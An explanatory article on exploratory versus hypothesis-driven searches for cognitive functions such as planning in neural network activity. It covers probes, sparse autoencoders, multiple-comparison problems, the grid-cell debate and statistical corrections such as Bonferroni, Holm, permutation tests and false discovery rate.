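# Exploratory and hypothesis-driven searches for cognitive functions in neural network activity

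## Two ways to look for a cognitive function inside a network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers in that arithmetic, so reading the code does not reveal how the network arrives at an answer. To find out, researchers record what happens inside the network while it runs. Some look for cognitive functions, meaning capacities that a psychologist would recognise, such as planning ahead, a sense of number, or keeping track of what another person believes. Much of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For example, when a language model finishes a couplet with a good rhyme, it may select the rhyme word before it begins the line or only when the last word is due, and the finished couplet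 looks the same either way.

Researchers can scan many internal quantities and report the ones that correlate with the function, or they can name one quantity beforehand and test only that. The strength of the evidence from a match differs between the two approaches, even if the recordings and statistics are identical.

### Units, directions and features

The smallest thing to measure in a network is a unit, which is one number the network computes for each input, such as the output of one artificial neuron. Its value on a given input is called its activation. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a neuron receives the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products to get 0.666. If the sum were negative, this neuron would output zero. A neuron that gives high values for German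 text and low values for everything else appears to detect German.

Information can be spread across many units. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the details of a task from the population of neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively on its own. Many studies therefore work with directions. A direction is a weighted combination of many units' activations, treated as a single quantity, such as half of one unit's activation minus a third of another's, and so on through the layer.

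One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple and usually linear model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. The researcher supplies activations for, say, a thousand texts, each labeled as German or not. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups, and the researcher tests the probe on texts not used in training. Feucht and Bau also describe probes limited to a fixed number of neurons. If the limit is one, training a probe means searching for the single most informative neuron.

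A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, or SAE feature, corresponds to a direction in the activations, and the researcher names it afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A transcoder is similar, but it rewrites the computation that a layer performs instead of the activations. Neither method gives a definitive list of the network's parts. SAE features are partly a product of the method. Hu and colleagues note that they are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity, and that individual features can change when the autoencoder is retrained.

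### Scoring one unit

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A researcher has a network with 50,000 units and a set of 200 prompts. Of these, 100 require planning ahead, such as requests for a line of verse that ends in a rhyme for a given word. The other 100 are matched prompts that do not require planning, such as requests for an unrhymed line of the same length on the same subject. The researcher runs all 200 prompts through the network and records every unit's activation at the last token of each prompt, which gives 200 numbers per unit and ten million in total. The researcher also labels each prompt 1 for planning or 0 for no planning.

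A unit's score is its correlation *r* with the label. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear association. For two groups of equal size the formula is short:

*r* = (*M*₁ − *M*₀) / 2*s*

Here *M*₁ is the unit's average activation on the planning prompts, *M*₀ is its average on the matched prompts, and *s* is the standard deviation of all 200 activations. A unit that averages 0.9 on the planning prompts and 0.7 on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores *r* = 0.2. This is a modest score, since the two groups of activations overlap heavily and the label accounts for only 4% of the variance (the square of *r*).

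Even a unit that has nothing to do with planning will rarely have exactly the same average activation on two sets of 100 prompts, so a score of 0.2 could be due to chance. The null hypothesis for one unit is that its activation and the label are unrelated, and that any association in the sample is accidental. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. One way to estimate it is to assign the 200 labels to the prompts at random, recompute *r*, repeat this many thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled score is at least as far from zero as the real one. For *r* = 0.2 and 200 prompts, that happens in roughly five shuffles out of a thousand, so *p* is about 0.005. By convention, many researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

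The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a small p-value does not show which difference between the two sets of prompts the unit responds to. The calculation also assumes that the researcher picked the unit without seeing its score.

### Resembling, encoding and using

Suppose some unit does score well. Three different claims are now within reach, and published work often runs them together.

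The most cautious claim is that the unit's activity *resembles* the function: it is high when the prompt requires planning and low when it does not. This claim does little more than describe the recordings. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) gives an example from a model whose units lie on a simulated sheet of brain tissue. The study compared responses to different kinds of input and found groups of units selective for language, demanding mathematical problems and "mentalizing", or thinking about other minds. It likens each group to a network in the human brain. Selectivity, measured as *d′* (the difference between two average responses in standard deviations), was 1.39 for language but only 0.15 for mentalizing. At 0.15, the responses to the two kinds of input overlap almost entirely, even though the difference across 598 units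 was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

A stronger claim is that the network *encodes* the property, meaning that its activity carries information about planning itself and would do so on other prompts too. In the invented example, a unit that responds to the word "rhyme" would resemble planning perfectly without encoding it. The meaning of "encodes" varies between writers. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) classify how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything on which it statistically depends, provided the dependence is not spurious. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and one cell in the visual cortex represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once. A stricter sense also requires that the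 information matter for the system's goals, or be in a format that later stages could readily read, or both. The retina's output lacks such a format, because it contains the identity of every object in view but in a form too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. The usual evidence that a format is usable is that a linear probe can extract the information.

The third claim is that the network *uses* the encoded property to produce its behaviour. To test this, researchers have to intervene in the network's activity. In an ablation, they remove or replace the activity of a unit or direction and observe how the output changes.

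Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a language model can encode information at a position without using it there. They gave models the first line of a couplet, ending for instance in "fright", and trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word of the second line from activations at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. In the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probes predicted the rhyme much better at the line break than at the positions just after it. Ma and Rui call this a "planning-compatible representation". They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The replacement had almost no effect in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, which relied on the last word of the first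 line throughout. The intervention covered only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% is a rough figure, but the difference between the models is large.

Activity that resembles a cognitive function is also a poor guide to what the network uses to perform it. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) selected the 1% of units that best distinguished stories about false beliefs from similar stories about misleading photographs. Silencing these units did not hurt performance on tests of reasoning about beliefs significantly more than silencing random units or the units with the weakest response. Silencing units selected with arithmetic problems hurt performance on those tests more than silencing the "belief" units did. The selection used only ten stories of each kind, so it may have picked the wrong units,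 and units that support reasoning about beliefs may still exist.

Some researchers apply an even stricter test to planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, consider a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future tokens, but nobody would say that it plans. They therefore require an internal representation of a future word that causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. A model meets both conditions if it completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because a representation of "accountant" is already active. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models writing couplets often identify a rhyme in advance but seldom build the line towards it. This is consistent with what Ma and Rui found in the same model family using a different method. *Detecting and Characterizing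 Planning in Language Models* (2025) also treats encoding a future token and influencing the output as separate conditions, and requires both.

Of the three claims, the one about use does not quite imply the other two. Baker and colleagues recall that neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives it to snap at prey, but still dispute what the activity there represents. Similarly, silencing a unit might ruin a network's rhymes because the unit matters to all writing, planned or not.

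### Choosing the hypothesis before or after

In an exploratory search, the researcher scans many candidates and chooses a hypothesis after seeing which of them fit the data. A hypothesis-driven search tests a claim that was fixed before anyone examined the test data. The distinction took its present form in psychology, where many published findings failed to replicate and critics partly blamed researchers for presenting hypotheses found in the data as if they had come first. One remedy was preregistration, in which researchers file a dated public record of their hypotheses and analyses before they look at the data.

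Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think that this way of drawing the line wrongly implies that exploration starts with no ideas and that any statistical procedure is acceptable if it is labelled "exploratory". The statistician John Tukey, who championed exploratory data analysis, wanted thorough description of the data and advised against significance tests at that stage. Feest and Devezer argue that exploration always rests on prior assumptions and that researchers should state them. They are plainly right about networks, because nobody can scan for planning units without first deciding which prompts require planning.

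The time and effort an experiment takes strongly influence which kind of search people choose. Kuzovkin (2020), in *Understanding Information Processing in Human Brain by Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, observes that neuroscientists started with hypotheses because experiments were slow and aimless ones often yielded nothing, and that automated analysis is shifting the balance toward exploration. Exploration is easier still in artificial networks, since a single pass over the prompts records every unit. But easier recording does not make hypotheses more precise. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field seldom stated concrete hypotheses or the outcomes that would count for and against them.

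Most actual studies fix some things in advance and use the data to determine others. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, come close to the invented example. They fixed their contrasts in advance, taking them from brain-imaging experiments on reasoning about other minds, and used the data to select the units. They generated 100 new texts for each condition, ran a t-test (a standard comparison of two averages) on every unit and kept at most the top 1%. Ma and Rui chose the line break as the place where a plan might form, but they examined every layer of the network and reported the one with the largest effect. Within each layer, they found the direction by training the probe.

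*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify because it uses an exploratory scan to test a prior hypothesis. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in four domains, such as language and social reasoning, each of which engages its own network in the human brain. They hypothesized that tasks that share a brain network would also share neurons in a language model. For each task, they ranked all the model's neurons by estimated importance and kept the top 0.1%. The average overlap was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. They ranked neurons separately for each task, so the method had no built-in preference for shared ones. However, tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, and they needed further controls to show that this did not explain the overlap. An exploratory scan can therefore be part of a hypothesis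 test, as long as the hypothesis is not chosen from the scan's results.

The two researchers in the running example use the same network, prompts, labels and formula, but they choose the unit differently. Researcher A computes *r* for all 50,000 units and takes the top-ranked one as the candidate for planning. Researcher B names one unit before running any of the 200 prompts, perhaps based on an earlier experiment with other prompts, and computes *r* only for that unit. A's search is not purely exploratory, because A fixed the contrast and the score in advance. B could also have committed to more, such as whether *r* should be positive and how small a value would count as failure. If A's top-ranked unit happens to be the one B named, both researchers have the same 200 activations and the same *r*, and the shuffling procedure gives both the same p-value for that unit. Only B can take this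 p-value at face value, because A picked the unit for its score.

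## Counting how many chances a search gives itself

Suppose the network in the example has no planning unit, and none of its 50,000 units has any real association with the label. Any nonzero score is then an accident of which 200 prompts the researcher happened to write. Researcher B, who named one unit beforehand, has a 5% chance of getting *p* below 0.05 and drawing the wrong conclusion. Researcher A runs the same test on every unit and so has 50,000 chances to get a false positive instead of one.

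### False positives in a broad scan

Call the number of tests *m* and the threshold for significance α (here 0.05). When the null hypothesis is true, a test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all *m* of them avoid it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

The chance of at least one false positive is 5% for a single test, passes 50% at 14 independent tests, and reaches 99.4% at 100. At 50,000 tests, the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 10^1,100.

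The expected number of false positives is *m* × α, because each test contributes α on average. For researcher A, this is 2,500 units. If the units are independent, the actual count will almost always fall between 2,350 and 2,650. A could publish a list of about 2,500 "planning units", each with *p* below 0.05, and might conclude that planning is spread across 5% of the network.

*Reproducible exploratory analysis*, an online teaching unit for neuroscientists, works through such a case. It tests the activity of 200 rat neurons against 100 signals, most of them stock prices and the rest measures of the rat's position. Chance alone should produce about 1,000 significant results among the 20,000 pairs, and the analysis finds 1,104. The surplus suggests that some of the results are real, which is plausible because neuroscientists have long known that some rat neurons track position. But most of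 the 1,104 must be noise, and an uncorrected list does not separate the neurons that track position from those that match stock prices by chance.

Sparse autoencoders offer even more candidates than a single layer of neurons. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a dictionary of 32,768 features for one layer of a small language model and warned that a search this wide will find many apparent correlations with any target. If each feature were tested at the 0.05 level against a label unrelated to any of them, about 1,640 would pass by chance.

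Some studies keep a fixed share of the units instead of using a threshold, as Jamaa and colleagues did when they selected the top 1%. Such a rule always selects some units. In the example it would select 500, and nearly all of them would have scores beyond ±0.18 even if the network had no planning units.

### The best score that chance can produce

Even if Researcher A reports only the best unit rather than all 2,500, the best of 50,000 chance scores is still high, and we can calculate how high.

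The calculation uses Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation into a quantity with a nearly normal distribution:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

If the true correlation is zero, *z* has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, the standard deviation is 0.071. A score of *r* = 0.2 corresponds to *z* = 0.203, which is 2.8 standard deviations from zero. Any single unit is unlikely to score at least that far from zero by chance, but more than 200 of the 50,000 units will.

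In half of all searches, at least one of 50,000 independent chance scores will lie more than 4.35 standard deviations from zero, because each score has a probability of about 0.000014 of doing so, counting both directions. Multiplying 4.35 by the standard deviation of 0.071 gives *z* = 0.31, which converts back to |*r*| = 0.30 for the best unit. In nine searches out of ten, the best chance score lies between about 0.28 and 0.33.

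Researcher A should expect to find a unit with *r* = 0.30 even in a network with no planning unit. Taken by itself, such a unit looks convincing, because its average activations on the two sets of prompts differ by 0.6 standard deviations and its p-value is about one in 70,000.

A rougher calculation shows how this figure depends on the size of the search. The tails of a normal distribution shrink approximately as e^(−*x*²/2), where *x* is the distance from the centre in standard deviations. Of *m* chance scores, then, roughly *m* × e^(−*x*²/2) lie beyond *x*. The best score lies about where this number falls to one, which happens at *x* = √(2 ln *m*). Since one standard deviation is about 1/√*n* on the scale of *r*,

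largest chance |*r*| ≈ √(2 ln *m* / *n*)

This gives 0.33 for the example, a little too high, because the shortcut ignores a factor that makes the tails thinner. It does get the dependence right. The number of tests enters only through its logarithm, while the number of prompts enters directly. The more exact method gives these typical values for the largest chance score:

| Independent tests | 200 prompts | 800 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
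|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Searching a network one-tenth the size lowers the best chance score only from 0.30 to 0.27. Increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 800 lowers it from 0.30 to 0.15. To get that same reduction with 200 prompts, researcher A would have to search only about 20 units instead of 50,000.

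High scores are more likely to arise by chance when a search uses few prompts. Jamaa and colleagues used ten stories of each kind to select their "belief" units. With 20 inputs, the best of 50,000 chance scores would be around 0.8.

However, the extra prompts have to be new. Rewording each of the 200 prompts three times produces 800 texts, but these give much less information than 800 different prompts would, because a unit that happens to respond to one version will probably respond to the others. Adding prompts also does not remove a real difference between the two sets, such as the word "rhyme" appearing in only one of them.

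### When units resemble one another

So far the calculations have treated units as independent, which they are not. Units in the same layer receive the same inputs, and many respond to similar things.

The expected number of false positives is the same whether or not the tests are related, because averages add up the same way in both cases. But relationships between the tests do affect how widely the count varies from one search to the next. In the extreme case where all 50,000 units are copies of one another, 95% of searches find nothing and 5% find 50,000 planning units, which still averages 2,500. A's risk of a false positive is then the same as B's.

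Real networks fall in between. If the units came in 500 groups of 100 identical copies, A would in effect be running 500 tests, and the best chance score would typically be 0.22 instead of 0.30. The formulas above therefore tend to overstate the danger when they use the raw number of units. Researchers don't know the effective number of tests in advance and have to estimate it from the activations, for instance by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search.

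Correlated units also produce misleading patterns. In the network with groups of 100, a single coincidence would give 100 units the same score. A researcher might mistake these for a population of planning units that each provide independent evidence.

### Choices that multiply the tests

The figure of 50,000 assumes that researcher A made every other decision before looking. But a search like this involves many small decisions, and papers rarely report the alternatives. Activations can come from the last token of the prompt, the token before it, the word to be rhymed, the first token of the reply or an average over the whole prompt. The label can mark every prompt that asks for a rhyme, only those where the model produced one, or how difficult the rhyme was. The score can be a correlation, a rank correlation, the accuracy of the best cut-off or a measure of shared information.

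Five positions, three labels and four statistics give 60 versions of the analysis. Running them all on 50,000 units makes 3 million tests, of which 150,000 should pass at the 0.05 level by chance. The best score expected by chance, on the scale of *r*, rises to about 0.35. This is an upper estimate because the 60 versions share much of their data and are far from independent.

The small step from 0.30 to 0.35 changes what a reader should conclude. Suppose A reports a unit with *r* = 0.35 and mentions only the best-scoring version of the analysis. A reader who allows for 50,000 tests will calculate that chance would produce a score this high in about 1.5% of searches. If A tried 3 million independent combinations, the correct figure is nearly 60%.

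Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom, a term from *False-Positive Psychology* (2011) by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn. They simulated experiments with no real effect and gave the simulated researcher four options: choosing between two related outcome measures, adding participants if the first result was not significant, taking gender into account or not, and dropping one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the rate of false positives from 5% to between 8% and 13%. All four together raised it to 61%. They also used this kind of flexibility in an experiment with real students to get a statistically significant but impossible result, that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made the students more than a year younger.

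This problem can arise without dishonesty. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that it arises even when a researcher runs a single test, if the data influenced the choice of test. Imagine that B has named a unit but not a token position. B plots the unit's average activations at all five positions, notices a clear gap at one of them, and tests only that one. B can truthfully report having calculated one p-value. But if the gap had appeared at another position, B would have tested that one instead. If the positions were independent, the probability of a false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

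The p-value is wrong because it is calculated as if B would have run the same test on any data with no real association. B chose the test after looking at the data, and the shuffles that produced the p-value did not repeat that step. If B had been free to choose among all 60 versions of the analysis, the probability of a false positive could have been as high as 95%, even though B named the unit in advance.

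Gelman and Loken object to p-values calculated as if the researcher had not looked at the data, though their argument is sometimes misread as a ban on looking. Their argument means that the number of tests in a paper is only a lower limit on the size of the search. Often even the researcher could not give the full number, because it includes analyses that nobody ran.

### Letting the description vary

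Researcher A kept the function fixed and varied the unit, but a search can also fix the unit and vary the description. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, developed an automatic method for this. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image network trained to recognise scenes, using pictures in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. For each unit, they marked the places in the pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5%, then looked for the concept whose marked areas matched best. The score was the area where the unit was active and the concept was present, divided by the area where at least one of these was true, so a perfect match scores 1.

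An earlier method used only single concepts, but Mu and Andreas let the search combine them with AND, OR and NOT, so a description could be "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The average score of the best description rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. The single-concept method labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. For the same unit, a ten-part formula that listed baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places but excluded football fields scored 0.17.

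This is a plausible improvement, because a unit that responds to sports grounds in general would look like a poor bullring detector. But the number of candidate descriptions also grew enormously. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for counting them. If *c* is the number of concepts and *o* the number of ways to join two of them, the number of formulas with exactly *k* different concepts is

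*o*^(*k*−1) × *c* × (*c* − 1) × … × (*c* − *k* + 1)

With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, there are 1,105 descriptions of length one, about 3.7 million of length two and 12 billion of length three. At length ten there are around 5 × 10³⁴. Many of these are duplicates, since "water OR river" and "river OR water" mean the same thing, but the number of distinct descriptions still grows quickly with length.

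No computer can check every possible formula one by one, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas at each length and extends only those. The search still examines about 300,000 formulas for each unit, and it can miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin devised a method that always finds the best formula, and found that 10–40% of the beam-search descriptions were not optimal when concepts overlapped in the pictures. For those units, the published description depends partly on where the search stopped.

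Allowing longer formulas can hardly lower the best score, because a search that allows ten concepts still includes every one-concept description. The rise from 0.059 to 0.099 was statistically significant (*p* = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but we should expect some rise for any unit, even one with random activity. If formulas could pick out any set of inputs, every possible unit would have a formula that fits it perfectly, and we would learn nothing about any unit from the fit. The improvement is informative only if it exceeds what the same search achieves on units with random activity.

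Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. Such inspection can add another round of searching. For example, they interpreted "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, a concept that nobody had marked in the pictures. They may be right, but a person who looks for something that the parts of a formula have in common can often find it. Their other evidence is less vulnerable to this problem. They used the descriptions to make new inputs, pasting in image patches or inserting words, and these changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. A description that fitted the original pictures only by luck would be unlikely to pass such a test.

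### Training networks until the pattern appears

A search can also extend to the network itself, because training depends on many settings and on random starting values. A researcher who does not find the expected pattern can change one of these and train again. Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether such retraining explains a well-known result about grid cells.

Grid cells are neurons in rats and other mammals that become active whenever the animal is at one of many regularly spaced locations, which form a triangular lattice across the room. Researchers associate grid cells with path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. From 2018 onwards, several groups trained artificial networks on path integration and reported units with grid-like activity. The results were striking because they suggested that the task alone had produced these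 units, which would help explain why brains have grid cells.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how often this happens. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, the training method, the random seed and how the network had to report the position. A network counted as a path integrator if its error was below 10 cm. They deliberately set a generous criterion for grid cells, requiring only one unit to score above a threshold on a standard measure of "gridness". They also focused on settings close to those that had worked for others, which should have favoured grid cells.

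Most of the networks learned path integration, but few developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended on the form of the output. Grids did not appear in networks trained to output coordinates or simple bumps of activity, each centred on one location. They appeared when each output had a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and then only for particular shapes of bump and ring. In one set of 1,086 runs within the range where theory predicted grids, only one run did as well as the best-known recipe, and two runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had chosen the outputs after the fact, with the known shape of grid cells as an implicit goal, and that such models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if nobody had already discovered them.

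The error they describe differs from the one in the planning example, where a unit that scores 0.30 by luck will score close to zero on new prompts. A grid-like unit in a trained network is real, and recording it for longer will only confirm that. The doubtful step is generalising from that network to the task, because a reader who sees one network with grid cells cannot tell whether the researcher trained one network or thousands.

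The best-known theory being challenged came from Sorscher, Mel and their colleagues, who had published a first version in 2019. They replied within weeks in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that the new results agreed with their theory, since grid cells appeared robustly when it predicted them and failed to appear when it did not. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) states explicitly that triangular grids require outputs with an inhibitory surround and units whose activity cannot be negative. Three quite different architectures all developed such grids under these conditions.

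This reply is serious because a theory that specifies when a pattern will and will not appear can be proved wrong in a way that a search through settings cannot, and thousands of failures outside its conditions do not count against it. But it does not settle the matter. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that their objection had always been to papers that credited path integration for grids when the outputs were designed to produce them, not to fine-tuning. They also pointed to failures inside the predicted range. The two sides disagreed about how sensitive the recipe was to the width of the bumps, partly because the critics' study covered widths of 8 to 20 cm and the reply covered 11 to 13 cm.

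By then, the critics had also examined whether the required outputs exist in brains. The natural candidates are place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is at a particular spot. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) compared the theory's assumptions with data from 320 recording sessions. The place cells did not cover space as uniformly as the theory requires, and published recordings from inside place cells showed no sign of the inhibitory ring.

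Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider the sensitivity to settings interesting but "clearly not fatal since the brain could simply use these parameters". They are more troubled by the unrealistic outputs. Still, they conclude from later models that networks robustly develop grid cells if they have to integrate paths, represent position accurately and respect biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. Path integration thus seems necessary to the explanation but not sufficient, which is a weaker conclusion than the original claim, though stronger than the critics' results alone would suggest.

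Dorrell and Whittington also explain why this took so long. A pattern in a trained network may result from any of the choices in its architecture and training, and testing all of them is often difficult. As a remedy, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete proposed in 2022 that researchers report the conditions under which a pattern fails to appear as well as those under which it does. For a claim about planning units, that would include the networks in which the researcher looked for such units and found none.

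## Correcting for the size of the search and testing on fresh data

With 50,000 units to choose from, researcher A will usually find one that scores about 0.30 by chance. A can still run a valid search by requiring a higher score than B needs, or by testing the selected unit on prompts that weren't used to select it.

### One threshold for the whole search

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at 5% or less by dividing the 5% threshold for a single test by the number of tests. For A, a unit counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. This works however the units relate to one another, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

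Fisher's transformation converts the p-value into a score. A p-value of one in a million corresponds to 4.89 standard deviations from zero. With 200 prompts, one standard deviation is 0.071, so A needs a score of about 0.34. B, who tests one named unit, needs 1.96 standard deviations, or a score of 0.14.

A strict threshold also makes a search miss units with real correlations. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that exists. Suppose one unit's true correlation with planning, over all prompts of this kind, is 0.25. Its score will vary around 0.25 from one set of 200 prompts to another, and A detects the unit only if the score happens to exceed 0.34, which occurs in about one search in ten.

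| Units tested | p-value needed | Score needed | Chance of detecting the unit | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 95% | 200 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 71% | 340 |
| 500 | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 38% | 470 |
| 50,000 | 0.000001 | 0.34 | 10% | 660 |

The correction keeps A's broad search valid, but A will probably miss the unit. A narrower hypothesis restores the statistical power if it includes the right unit. If the network has only one real unit, testing a single guess is more likely to find it than scanning every unit when the guess has more than about a 10% chance of being right. A shortlist of 20 does better than the scan when it has more than about a 13% chance of including the real unit. A shortlist drawn at random would do far worse than the scan.

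A researcher can also hedge by splitting the permitted 5% evenly between the shortlist and the rest of the network before looking. A real unit then has a 64% chance of detection if it is on the shortlist and 7% if it is not. A can also write more prompts, and about 660 would give the full scan the power that B has with 200. The extra prompts are worthwhile in an artificial network, where they take little effort to run, but much less so in a brain scanner.

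Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a method that can detect more associations than Bonferroni's while keeping the same 5% limit on the chance of any false positive. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. To see why the limit holds, suppose that *k* of the units have no real association. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at most a 5% chance that any of these has a p-value below 0.05/*k*. If none does, Holm's procedure cannot pass any of them, because at least *k* units remain when it reaches the first of them, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*.

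Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method "uniformly better" than Bonferroni's. For A the difference is tiny, since 100 discoveries reduce the divisor only from 50,000 to 49,900. Holm's method helps more with a shortlist. If ten of 20 units have passed, the eleventh needs a p-value of 0.005 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025.

The same arithmetic applies when a researcher fixes the unit and searches for a description. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study methods that pick, from a list of candidate concepts, the one that best matches a neuron's activity on a set of pictures. They prove limits on how far the observed match can stray from the true one. If the match is the share of pictures on which neuron and concept agree, then with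 probability 1 − δ every candidate's observed match lies within

√[ln(2*c*/δ) / 2*n*]

of its true match, where *c* is the number of candidates and *n* the number of pictures. For 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.16 with 200 pictures and 0.02 with 10,000. The proof gives each candidate an equal share of the permitted error, just as Bonferroni does, so the number of candidates again matters only through its logarithm.

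Their formula counts only the concepts tried on one neuron. A researcher who also searches 50,000 neurons has to multiply the number of concepts by the number of neurons, which widens the margin by about 40%. Rare concepts are a bigger problem. Another common measure is the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to a picture with the concept than to one without it. For this measure, the bound requires 25 times as many pictures for a concept present in 1% of pictures as for one present in half. The guarantee is only that the chosen concept matches nearly as well as the best one on the list, which may still be a poor description.

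### Shuffling the labels and keeping the best score

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when units resemble one another, because it counts near-copies as separate tests. A permutation test on the maximum score avoids this. To run one, A shuffles the labels of the 200 prompts, recomputes *r* for all 50,000 units and records only the largest absolute value. After repeating this, say, 10,000 times, A sets the threshold at the value that this maximum exceeded in 5% of the shuffles. A unit's corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose maximum was at least as large as the unit's absolute *r* with the real labels.

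This controls the family-wise error rate because a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its maximum passes the threshold, as explained in *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-imaging statistics. Each shuffle moves only the labels, so it preserves the similarities between units' activations.

If all the units are independent, the threshold is about 0.34, the same as Bonferroni's. If they come in 500 groups of 100 identical copies, it falls to 0.27, and the chance of detecting a real unit with a correlation of 0.25 rises from 10% to 38%. A does not have to know about the groups. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) recommends permutation tests to brain researchers because they need few assumptions, though they require more computation. For a scan of single units, the extra computation is small because A can reuse the recorded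 activations without running the network again.

The test can also cover the other choices A made, as long as every shuffle repeats them. If A tried 60 combinations of position, label and statistic, each shuffle has to run all 60, convert the results to a common scale and keep the best. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA*, a guide from a large brain-imaging collaboration, likewise recommends correcting for every measure and hypothesis tested as well as every location. But A can repeat only choices that follow a rule. If A dropped one prompt because its activations looked odd, there is no obvious way to repeat that decision in 10,000 shuffles.

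### Accepting a few false positives

A search for candidates to test in further experiments may not need to exclude every false positive, because a few among hundreds of units do little harm. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive.

Their procedure ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The researcher chooses a tolerable rate *q* and finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is no larger than *q* × *i*/*m*. That result and all those ranked before it count as discoveries.

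Benjamini and Hochberg applied this procedure to a trial that had compared two heart-attack treatments on 15 outcomes. Nine p-values were below 0.05, and the smallest four were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019 and 0.0095. The fourth was for deaths in hospital, the most important outcome. Only the first three are below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033, and Holm's method gives the same result. With *q* = 0.05, the limit at rank four is 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.013, so the difference in deaths is also significant. None of the larger p-values meets its limit.

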